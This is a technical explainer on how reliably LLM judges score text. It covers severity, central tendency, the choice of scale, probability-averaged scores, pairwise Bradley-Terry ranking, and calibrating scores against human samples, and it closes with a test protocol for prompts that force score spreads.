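All 11 judges that marked the English essays were harsher than the trained raters. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Haiku 4.5's average error would be about 2.8 points, and the difference between the two trained raters' averages would be 0.07 points, or 0.8% of the range.

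The correlations don't show these differences. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had correlations of 0.50 and 0.53 with the human scores, but their average scores for the same Portuguese essays were 219 points apart. A correlation of about 0.5 also understates how well the judges ordered the essays, because the human scores contain noise too. On the English sets, the best judge's correlation with one trained rater was between 0.51 and 0.69, while the two trained raters' correlation with each other was between 0.62 and 0.77.

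A judge's severity can change with the essays, the model version and the rubric, so a single measurement can't be assumed to hold everywhere. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly generous with the Portuguese essays and harsh with the English ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Sunkavalli had the judges give the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five part scores, the shift in severity ranged across judges from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' order from harshest to most lenient (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), but paraphrasing the English one changed it considerably (0.56).

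Where there is a pass mark, a severe judge can fail many essays that human raters would pass. With a pass mark of 600 for the Portuguese essays, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. For one English set, Sunkavalli used a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and took the second trained rater as the standard. The share of essays wrongly failed ranged from 11% to 86% across the judges, compared with 4% for the first trained rater.

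The study did not show that severity affects which judge looks best. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their quadratic-weighted kappa with the human scores, then removed each judge's average error and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest change was 0.029, below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could have missed changes smaller than about 0.11.

### Some judges avoid the ends of the scale

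Central tendency is a different fault, in which a rater scores poor work too high and good work too low. The scores are too close together, even when their average is exactly right, so a wider spread might help.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a medical test. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave four judges 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of them, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a human score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 used the ends of the scale even less.

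Some of this is unavoidable, because any error on a drawing that deserves a 5 has to be downwards. The same limit applies to an image model that the researchers trained on such drawings, which makes it a useful comparison. Its rate of errors towards the middle was 25.6%, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also made larger errors overall, which could account for part of the difference.

Clinicians use the test to screen for cognitive impairment. Zhang and colleagues treated a score of 3 or lower as a sign of possible impairment and compared the results with those from the human scores:

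| Scorer | Possible impairment correctly flagged | Intact drawings correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 31% |
| Trained image model | 91% | 85% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would send 72% of people with intact drawings for unnecessary follow-up. These false alarms come from drawings that deserved a 4 or a 5 and got a 3 or less. Lowering a 5 to a 4 doesn't cause a false alarm, because a 4 still counts as intact. Raising a 0 to a 1 makes the impairment look milder but doesn't hide a case at this threshold. The harm from central tendency therefore depends on where the threshold is.

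It is less clear that an instruction to use the whole scale would help. GPT-5 gave 5s to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can use the top score but avoids it. The figures would also fit a judge that can't tell a 4 from a 5. Such a judge would give more 5s to both groups if the prompt encouraged extreme scores.

Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score, helped somewhat. GPT-5 recognised 52% of the 5s, up from 22%, but only 41% of the 0s, up from 35%. The researchers also removed medical language in case it was making the judge cautious, but the results got worse, with GPT-5 recognising only 5% of the 5s.

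The essay study also found central tendency, but not everywhere. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Regression to the mean exaggerates these gaps. Some essays are in the top fifth partly because a human marker was generous, and a second marker would tend to score them lower too.

To avoid it, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first trained rater's scores and compared the judges with the second rater. All 11 judges still compressed the scores on two of the four sets. The third set had no such pattern. On the fourth, which contained long narratives, most judges separated weak and strong essays more than the human rater did. So a rule that widens the spread would suit the two sets with compressed scores but worsen the narrative scores.

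### Agreement depends on the task

A judge that agrees well with people on one task may hardly agree with them on another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), participants worked with a chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 on four criteria. To check GPT-5's scores, three people scored 54 results from each task with the same rubric.

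GPT-5's rank correlation with the average score of the three human raters was 0.575 for pictures, 0.171 for messages and 0.156 for acronyms. The correlation between raters was also low, at 0.387, 0.280 and 0.226 respectively. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.301 for GPT-5 and 0.298 between raters, and the paper concludes that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

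This comparison favours the judge, because the average of three raters contains less noise than one rater's scores and is easier to agree with. If every pair of raters has a correlation of r, a fourth person's correlation with the average of the other three should be

r√3 / √(1 + 2r)

This formula gives a fairer standard:

| Task | Between two raters | Fourth person with the average (estimate) | GPT-5 with the average |
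|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Messages | 0.280 | 0.39 | 0.171 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

GPT-5 was probably at least as good as another person at comparing pictures, where it had a target image to check against. It was probably worse at judging messages and humour. With only 54 results per task, the correlations of 0.171 and 0.156 could be due to chance. Spreading the scores for acronyms would mostly enlarge differences that people don't recognise.

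Average scores matched human scores more closely than rankings matched human rankings. On average, GPT-5 scored results from GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and results from Claude models 0.15 points higher.

### Is a scale from 0 to 5 best?

The choice of scale also affects how well judges agree with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six judges score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, with fractions allowed. They then compared the students' average for each item with the judges' average:

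| Scale | Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement with human scores was highest overall on the 0–5 scale, but it varied much more by task and judge than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it ranged from 0.517 for MT-Bench, which has open-ended questions, to 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Among individual judges, it ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. The 0–10 scale worked best for MT-Bench, though, and the 0–100 scale worked best for comparing sentences and for Mistral 7B.

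The students may be responsible for part of the poor result on the 0 to 10 scale. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed. The men's agreement with the judges also fell more, from 0.839 to 0.751, while the women's fell from 0.831 to 0.805. A few people who used the 0 to 10 scale in their own way could have produced much of the difference. The result makes 0 to 5 a sensible default, but it is not strong evidence that the scale is easier for judges to use.

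The panel averages also don't show how much the judges disagreed with one another. On the scale from 0 to 5, the reliability of the judges' average score was 0.573 for news summaries, compared with 0.930 for the students' average. If a developer uses one judge for such a task, its agreement with people is likely to be worse than the overall figures.

### How judges handle unusual scales

The study of thirteen scales by Kim and colleagues has no human scores, so it shows how much the scale changes a score but not which scale is most accurate. The 14.2% figure given earlier was for GPT-5-mini alone. Another comparison in the paper used 17 judges but only two of the scales, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. On science and mathematics questions, the share of scores that moved by more than ten points out of 100 was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 99.1% for Llama 3.1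 8B.

Llama 3.1 70B was an unstable judge, and nearly all of its scores changed, but it still ordered answers well. Its AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.888, close to GPT-5-mini's 0.913.

Part of the instability comes from a preference for round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently treating it as full marks, although it converts to only 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the share of scores that moved by more than ten points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, which has no exact answers, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

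The language of the instructions also affects the scores. When GPT-5-mini judged English responses from Arena-Hard on the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, 28.8% of its scores moved by more than ten points with an English prompt and 53.8% with a Korean one.

These results are a reason to define what the scores mean before setting a minimum distance between them. A minimum-spread rule requires two scores to be at least four points apart but doesn't define how good a response must be to earn either one.

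### Turning the scale upside down

A judge that follows its rubric should be able to use a scale on which 1 means excellent and 5 means poor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* They reversed the scale for seven judges on five benchmarks, then converted the results back, so that a 1 on a reversed five-point scale became a 5. They also ran the normal prompt twice to find out how often the scores would change anyway.

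Reversing the scale reduced agreement more than repeating the prompt did in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Gemma 4 31B gave the same score to 97.7% of news summaries when given the normal prompt again, but to only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, so most of its changes under reversal were ordinary variation. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, Gemma's agreement fell from 95.6% to 62.3%.

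The effect was usually smallest when the judge could check a summary's facts against an article and larger for coherence and relevance. The researchers suggest that judges rely more on the numbers when they have nothing external to check against, though some of their other results don't fit this explanation.

If a rank-then-score prompt numbers the ranks, a 1 can mean best in the ranking and worst in the scores within the same answer. The example prompt at the start avoids this by listing letters. Nobody seems to have tested whether numbered ranks cause errors in the scores that follow, but the reversal results make it a plausible risk.

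Averaging the normal and the converted scores raised the judges' rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, typically by 0.01 to 0.02. The largest rise, from 0.316 to 0.356 for GPT-4o-mini, could have been due to chance. Averaging any two scores also breaks ties and reduces noise, so the reversed scale may not account for all of the improvement.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

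Smaller changes to the prompt matter as well. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the responses and the criteria the same but changed how the prompt presented the five scores. These are the results for GPT-4o on BiGGen Bench, a collection of responses with human ratings:

| Presentation of the scores | Scores that changed | Rank correlation with people |
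|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, in ascending order | none (baseline) | 0.567 |
| 5 to 1, in descending order | 23.6% | 0.584 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 |
| Letters from E to A | 18.2% | 0.563 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 |

Roughly a fifth of the scores changed, but their correlation with human scores hardly did. Smaller judges were less stable. On the same benchmark, Qwen3 8B changed 46.2% of its scores when the rubric ran from 5 to 1. These figures overstate the effect of presentation because they include variation between runs, which the reversal study subtracts.

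No presentation was best for every judge. Roman numerals usually helped GPT-4o and usually hurt DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges. Each judge also tended towards particular scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5, while Mistral Small gave 4s more often than people did.

A reference answer had the largest effect. GPT-4o changed 45.5% of its scores on BiGGen Bench when the prompt included a reference answer worth a 5. The changes were mostly for the better, since a top-scoring reference consistently produced high agreement with human scores. References worth 1 to 4 were riskier because DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen judges tended to give the response the same score as the reference, much as earlier scores influenced the judges in the anchoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. A developer who wants to show a judge the middle of the scale should therefore include examples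 at several levels, as Zhang and colleagues did with the clock drawings.

### When does a wider spread bring scores closer to human ones?

Because judges can be too harsh, too generous or too central, a fixed spread can't correct them all. The table applies the four-point rule to four invented judges. Each judge scores four responses on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rule changes the scores as little as possible:

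| Judge | Human scores | Without the rule | With the rule | Average error without | Average error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too central | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 7, 6, 6, 5 | 8, 6, 6, 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Too harsh | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 7, 5, 5, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Too generous | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 9, 7, 7, 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Accurate | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 9, 7, 7, 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The rule helps only the first judge. The accurate judge needed no correction. For the harsh and generous judges, the rule improves one score, worsens another by the same amount, and doubles the gap between the best and worst scores, which was already right. Those judges' scores need a constant added or subtracted.

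Even a judge whose scores are too close together may not benefit, because stretching also enlarges its mistakes. Suppose someone has corrected the judge's average and now multiplies each score's distance from that average by k. The value of k that minimises the squared error is

k = r × (standard deviation of human scores) / (standard deviation of the judge's scores)

where r is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. If the judge's scores vary half as much as the human ones, the best value is 2r:

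| Correlation with people | Best value of k | What to do with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | Nearly double the spread |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Leave them alone |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Move them closer together |

For the Portuguese essays, the judges' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores. At that level, stretching a judge's scores reduces the squared error only if they vary less than about half as much as the human scores. With a correlation like the one for acronyms, moving the scores closer together would almost always reduce the error, even if they already look compressed.

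A minimum-spread rule ignores both quantities in the formula and, as described earlier, stretches the scores most where the judge sees the least difference.

In the essay study, Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's scores, then tested the corrections on other Portuguese essays. The root-mean-square error was 191 points without correction. Adding a constant to each judge's scores reduced it to 160. A linear correction, which can adjust the spread as well as the level, reduced it to 154, but the difference between the two corrections was too small to be certain. Most of the improvement came from correcting the level, which a minimum-spread rule is not designed to do. Most of the error remained after either correction because the judges and the people disagreed about individual essays.

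## How can a judge separate close responses without distorting its scores?

A judge's written scores often leave out some of the model's information about the responses. The easiest way to recover it is to calculate the score from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score. Separate comparisons can improve the ranking, and a sample of human scores can help correct scores that are too high or too low overall.

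### Average the score distribution

Suppose a judge scores two responses in separate calls, and its probabilities are as follows:

| Response | Score 7 | Score 8 | Score 9 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.2 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.8 |

With greedy decoding, A and B tie at 8. Using the mean score instead puts A ahead by 0.4 points and keeps both scores close to 8, while a rule requiring a four-point gap would turn the tie into a 10 and a 6.

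Wang and colleagues, whose measurements of GPT-4o's score distributions appeared earlier, compared the two methods using four judges. The mean picked the better response more often in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and datasets. The table shows the accuracy of two judges that scored responses separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, with ties counting as half right:

| Judge | Benchmark | Most likely score | Mean |
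|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the gain on RewardBench comes from tied pairs. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied 17% of the pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those. A finer scale did not prevent ties, since GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied 20% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 99.

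Written reasoning can undo part of the benefit because it narrows the distribution. When Llama explained its judgement before scoring, the accuracy of the mean on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. For GPT-4o it fell by only 0.6 points. The researchers tried only one short-explanation prompt per format, so a judge checking a long proof might still do better with reasoning.

Averaging also requires access to the probabilities, which some interfaces don't return. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that GPT-4o's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and that at least one of the nine possible scores was missing for typically more than 90% of texts. The mean may change little as a result, because the missing scores are unlikely ones.

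A developer can then sample several scores for each response and average them. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* averages eight per response. In the example above, each sampled score has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gap of 0.4 would have a standard error of 0.3 with eight samples per response and 0.2 with 18.

Averaging can't help much if the judge puts almost all its probability on one score. Licht and colleagues had models rate the negativity of campaign advertisements and compared the results with a human reference. Llama 3.3 70B concentrated its probability so heavily on single scores that its averaged scores stayed bunched. Its rank correlation with the reference was 0.89, close to the 0.91 for Qwen2.5 72B, but its typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Qwen. For such models, the probes in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses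 via Latent Information* may work better, though they require access to the model's internals.

### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use averaging to reduce two kinds of contradiction:

- **Score-comparison inconsistency:** the judge gives A a higher score than B but prefers B in a direct comparison. It also counts as a contradiction if only the scores or only the comparison shows a tie.
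- **Transitivity inconsistency:** the comparisons don't fit into one order. For example, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or it ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C.

For scores, their method has the judge use a 100-point scale, averages the probabilities and converts the result to a five-point scale. For comparisons, it runs the judge with the responses in both orders, adds up the probabilities for each outcome (win, tie or loss) and picks the outcome with the largest total. The baseline used the five-point score the judge wrote and called a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts.

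| Judge | Contradictory pairs | Sets of five with a transitivity error | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean better scores. If two scores tie but the comparison has a winner, breaking the tie with a coin toss would remove the contradiction half the time. The last column is better evidence because it uses answers that people had checked, but ties counted as wrong there too, which put the baseline at a disadvantage.

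Wang, Zhang and Choi's study of score distributions avoids this problem by giving half a point for a tie. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding the probabilities from both response orders before choosing a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. But it also raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because it produced a definite winner even in doubtful cases. Reporting the combined preference as a number between 0 and 1 lowered the error to 0.222. A developer should keep that number instead of storing only the winner.

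The method doesn't make every judge consistent. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in reasoning gave contradictory judgements on 58.8% of pairs under the baseline and on 49.3% with the new method. The formula for converting scores to five points also needs care because, taken literally, it turns a scale from 1 to 100 into one from 0.04 to 4.04, which preserves the order of the scores but lowers their level.

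*TrustJudge* also recommends a small tolerance, so that responses with almost equal scores count as tied. A minimum-spread rule does the opposite by enlarging the gap between them.

### Ask for the level and the order in separate calls

Averaging works only if the judge can detect the difference while looking at one response. Comparing two responses can reveal more, as Landesberg's experiment with tied pairs showed, but a verdict on a pair says nothing about how good either response is. A developer can get the two kinds of information separately:

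1. Score each response alone against a rubric and average the score probabilities. The results of Li and colleagues make 0 to 5 a reasonable default scale.
2. Compare every pair of responses in both orders, with ties allowed.
3. Fit the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model to get one overall order.

As in the earlier formula for close pairs, the probability that response i beats response j depends only on the difference between their strengths, θᵢ − θⱼ. The software looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising

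Σ Wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. The simplest way to include a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also describes two extensions of the model that treat a tie as a separate outcome, which becomes more likely as the strengths get closer. With the half-win method, if A beats B six times, ties three times and loses once, it has 7.5 wins out of 10, and the gap in strength is ln(7.5 / 2.5) = 1.10.

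For n responses, this takes n scoring calls and n(n − 1) comparison calls. That is 16 calls for four responses and 100 for ten, compared with one call for a rank-then-score prompt. Comparing only some of the pairs takes fewer calls. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which counting wins did almost as well as the Bradley–Terry model when every pair was available, but Bradley–Terry did slightly better when some pairs were missing.

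The Bradley–Terry model assumes that responses can be ordered on a single scale, but some judges' verdicts are inconsistent with any such order. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three models at a time. Its verdicts violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was above 20% in both cases. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such verdicts can give unstable or distorted rankings. A developer should count the cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, before trusting the fitted order.

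Whether comparisons are worth using depends on the judge. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench by comparing responses and 88.0% by scoring them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, reaching 79.3%, than with comparisons, where it reached 74.2%. Licht and colleagues found that, with five examples in the prompt, averaged separate scores ordered their three sets of political texts at least as well as Bradley–Terry fits. It makes sense to try averaging separate scores first and add comparisons only if they improve agreement with people.

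Finer distinctions may also make little difference to the models trained on a judge's selections. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on responses selected with five scoring formats, including ratings and comparisons. These selections worked better than random ones, but the researchers detected no difference between the formats.

If the scores and comparisons disagree, a developer can give both responses the same score instead of forcing a gap. Suppose A scores 8.0 and B scores 8.2, but the comparisons consistently favour A. The smallest correction gives both 8.1. A program that needs to select one response can then pick A from the comparisons, and a program that applies a pass mark can use the 8.1.

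### Fitted strengths need anchors

Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry strength leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so the software has to fix a zero point, for example by making the strengths add up to zero. A set of four excellent responses and a separate set of four terrible ones will then both average zero.

Scores fitted to pairwise comparisons also have no natural unit. If one judge prefers A to B in 75% of comparisons, the gap is 1.10, but if a more consistent judge prefers A in 90%, the gap for the same two responses is 2.20. If a judge prefers A every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

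This will happen often with small sets, because a consistent judge's favourite wins every comparison. A weakly informative prior (a mild assumption that extreme strengths are unlikely) keeps the values finite. But when a judge always gives the same verdicts, the size of the gaps depends mostly on the prior. Another option is to fit the judge's preference probabilities instead of wins and losses, which *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls soft Bradley–Terry. The probabilities first need to be corrected for position effects.

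To turn strengths into meaningful scores, a developer can include anchors, which are responses with known human scores. Suppose two anchors have human scores of 4 and 8 and fitted strengths of −1 and +1. A straight line through them gives

score = 6 + 2θ

so responses with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7 score 7.8 and 7.4. With more than two anchors, the developer can also check whether a straight line is reasonable. The anchors should answer the same question as the new responses, because a comparison between answers to different questions has no clear meaning. This is manageable for a fixed benchmark but not for one-off questions from users.

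*JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) uses a fixed set of 20 anchor models to assess translations between Japanese and English. A judge compares a new model's translations of 70 texts with those of each anchor. This takes 1,400 comparisons, which cost about $7 at late-2025 prices. The benchmark fits each new model separately with the same anchor results, so adding another model later can't change its score.

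However, these anchors don't have human scores. The benchmark converts strengths to a scale from 0 to 10 on which 5 means average for the pool, not average quality. The formula also compresses score differences near the ends of the scale. The top two anchors won 96.2% and 92.9% of their comparisons and scored 9.94 and 9.89, while two in the middle won 58.1% and 49.8% and scored 6.72 and 5.12. The second-highest anchor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also the judge, so self-preference may have raised its score.

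*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, comes closer to anchoring on quality. For 346 questions, it includes answers known to fit the historical period and answers known not to. It places new answers on the same Bradley–Terry scale as these known answers. The researchers also checked the direction of the results against six human readers.

Without anchors, it is easy to reintroduce a forced spread by accident. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) had judges compare school essays in both orders, with ties allowed, and trained a small network to turn the verdicts into strengths. It then rescaled the strengths so that the best essay got the top mark and the worst the bottom mark. This worked well on a large public collection of essays, where GPT-4o's quadratic-weighted kappa with human marks was 0.653, compared with 0.509 for direct scoring. A large collection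 probably contains both very good and very bad essays, but the same formula would turn four nearly equal strengths of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1 into scores of 10, 5.5, 5.5 and 1.

### Fit the scores to a human sample

If a judge is too harsh or too generous, a developer can collect human scores for some responses and learn a correction. The best recent method is quantile matching, which Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, ranked first among 17 methods. It replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile:

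g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ turns that share into a human score. For example, if 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3.

The researchers tested it with four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets with five-point scales. They measured the results on responses they had not used to fit the correction. The uncorrected figures below follow from the improvements they report:

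| Measure (median) | Uncorrected | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Scores identical to the human score | 42% | 55% |
| Distance between judge and human distributions | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Usually, 100 to 200 human scores were enough to correct the judge's scores. Across the methods that learn gradually, stopping at 200 human scores typically gave a result 5–6% worse than the best point in the same run, and stopping at 100 gave one about 9% worse. Correction did not improve the order of the responses, and the median rank correlation stayed at 0.494. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where the rubric changes from item to item, so a developer should fit a separate correction for each kind of task.

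The earlier formula for stretching scores shows that matching the human spread is not always best for individual scores. When a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, a linear correction that matches the human mean and spread has the same average squared error as giving every response the average human score. Quantile matching is therefore better suited to comparing distributions than to grading one person's work with an unreliable judge, even though its absolute error in these tests was within 0.01 of the best.

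A smaller sample can also help. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 32 conversations with human ratings. Matching the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores to those of the human ratings reduced the average distance between the two distributions from 0.69 to 0.48. Matching the lowest and highest scores increased it to 0.81. Extreme scores are a poor basis for correction because one odd rating can move the whole scale.

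But a judge whose scores have a realistic distribution can still be poor at comparing responses. When the same researchers applied their correction to 200 voice calls about flight bookings, the judges' scores became much more similar to one another. Yet when the judges chose which of two calls had completed the task better, none beat the rule of picking the shorter call, which was right 65.0% of the time. Human raters agreed with the majority 84.2% of the time.

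A human sample can also correct a pass rate. Suppose it shows that a judge passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If the judge passes 66% of a new batch and θ is the true share of good responses, then

0.66 = 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

so θ is 60%. This fixes the overall rate without identifying which individual verdicts are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a human-labelled sample as essential for correcting this kind of bias.

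The correction lasts only as long as the judge and prompt stay the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five comparisons between model versions showed a change in severity too large to be chance. Son and colleagues also found that different prompts changed the scale of the scores but hardly changed the order. Developers should keep some human-scored responses and have the judge score them again after every update to the judge or prompt.

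### Calibration can't repair forced scores

Suppose four responses all deserve an 8 and another four all deserve a 4. The nearest scores that satisfy a rule requiring a four-point spread are 10, 8, 8 and 6 for the first set and 6, 4, 4 and 2 for the second. Both sets now contain a 6, but one of these responses deserves an 8 and the other a 4.

Any correction based on the score alone must treat the two 6s the same. If the two cases are equally common, the correction with the smallest squared error leaves both at 6, so each is still off by two points. More human scores won't help, because you can't tell from a 6 alone which set the response came from. Quantile matching could make the overall distribution look right while both errors remain.

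A correction that also uses the set's average could do better here, because the averages are still 8 and 4. But a real judge may change scores more than necessary, so its averages may shift too. The average also doesn't help when ten responses must get different whole-number scores from 1 to 10, because it is always 5.5.

The safer approach is to leave the rule out of the scoring prompt and, if another program needs distinct numbers, to spread the scores afterwards, as *GOPO* does.

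### A test for a spreading prompt

A developer can test a spreading prompt by writing four versions: a plain joint-scoring prompt, one with a ranking step, one with the minimum-spread rule and one with both. Any ban on ties should appear only in the two versions with the minimum-spread rule. The rubric, scale and responses should be the same in every version. The half-point limit below is a suggestion for a scale from 1 to 10, and the developer should choose the limit before the test starts.

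| Responses in the prompt | Result that clears the prompt | Result that condemns it |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical copies | Equal scores, or gaps no larger than with the plain prompt | A gap close to the required minimum |
| Four good responses, and separately four poor ones | Both averages stay close to human scores, and every good response beats every poor one | A good response scores below a poor one |
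| The same four responses in different orders | Scores change no more than when the same order runs again | Scores change clearly more |
| One response with three stronger ones, then with three weaker ones | Its score moves by less than half a point | Its score moves by a point or more |
| Four responses with different human scores | Order and gaps are closer to the human ones than with the plain prompt | No improvement, or larger errors |

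A shift between half a point and one point in the fourth test would be inconclusive and call for more sets.

A judge can pass the first test only if the prompt exempts equal responses from the minimum-spread rule or the judge ignores the rule. The test should also include close paraphrases, because a judge may recognise exact copies as a trick. Recording which position gets the highest score is also useful, since a judge may always favour the same position when the responses don't really differ.

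The third test can use the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, which put each response in every position once and directly after every other response once. Moving the first response to the end each time is not enough, because most responses keep the same neighbours.

Fifty sets of each kind should be enough to detect large effects. If scores vary by about half a point from run to run, the average shift in the fourth test will have a standard error of about 0.1 points. Each version needs 650 calls, including four repeats of one order for comparison, which makes 2,600 calls in total. At the price Lin and Lensenmayer paid per comparison, that would cost about $12, though prompts with four responses would probably cost more.

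Using all four versions shows where an error comes from. Here are some invented results:

| Version | Average error in points | Change from the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | – |
| Ranking step only | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Minimum-spread rule only | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| Both | 1.6 | +0.8 |

If the two effects simply added up, the error with both would be 1.2. The extra 0.4 would suggest that the rule magnifies mistakes in the ranking.

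Which test results matter depends on how the scores will be used. If a program uses them only to pick the best response, exaggerated gaps are acceptable as long as the top choice matches human choices more often and doesn't depend on the order of the responses. If the scores feed into pass marks, averages or rewards, failing any of the first four tests is enough reason to reject the prompt. Either way, the developer should also compare the prompt with averaged scores from separate calls, because forcing a spread has no accuracy advantage if it does no better than those averages.
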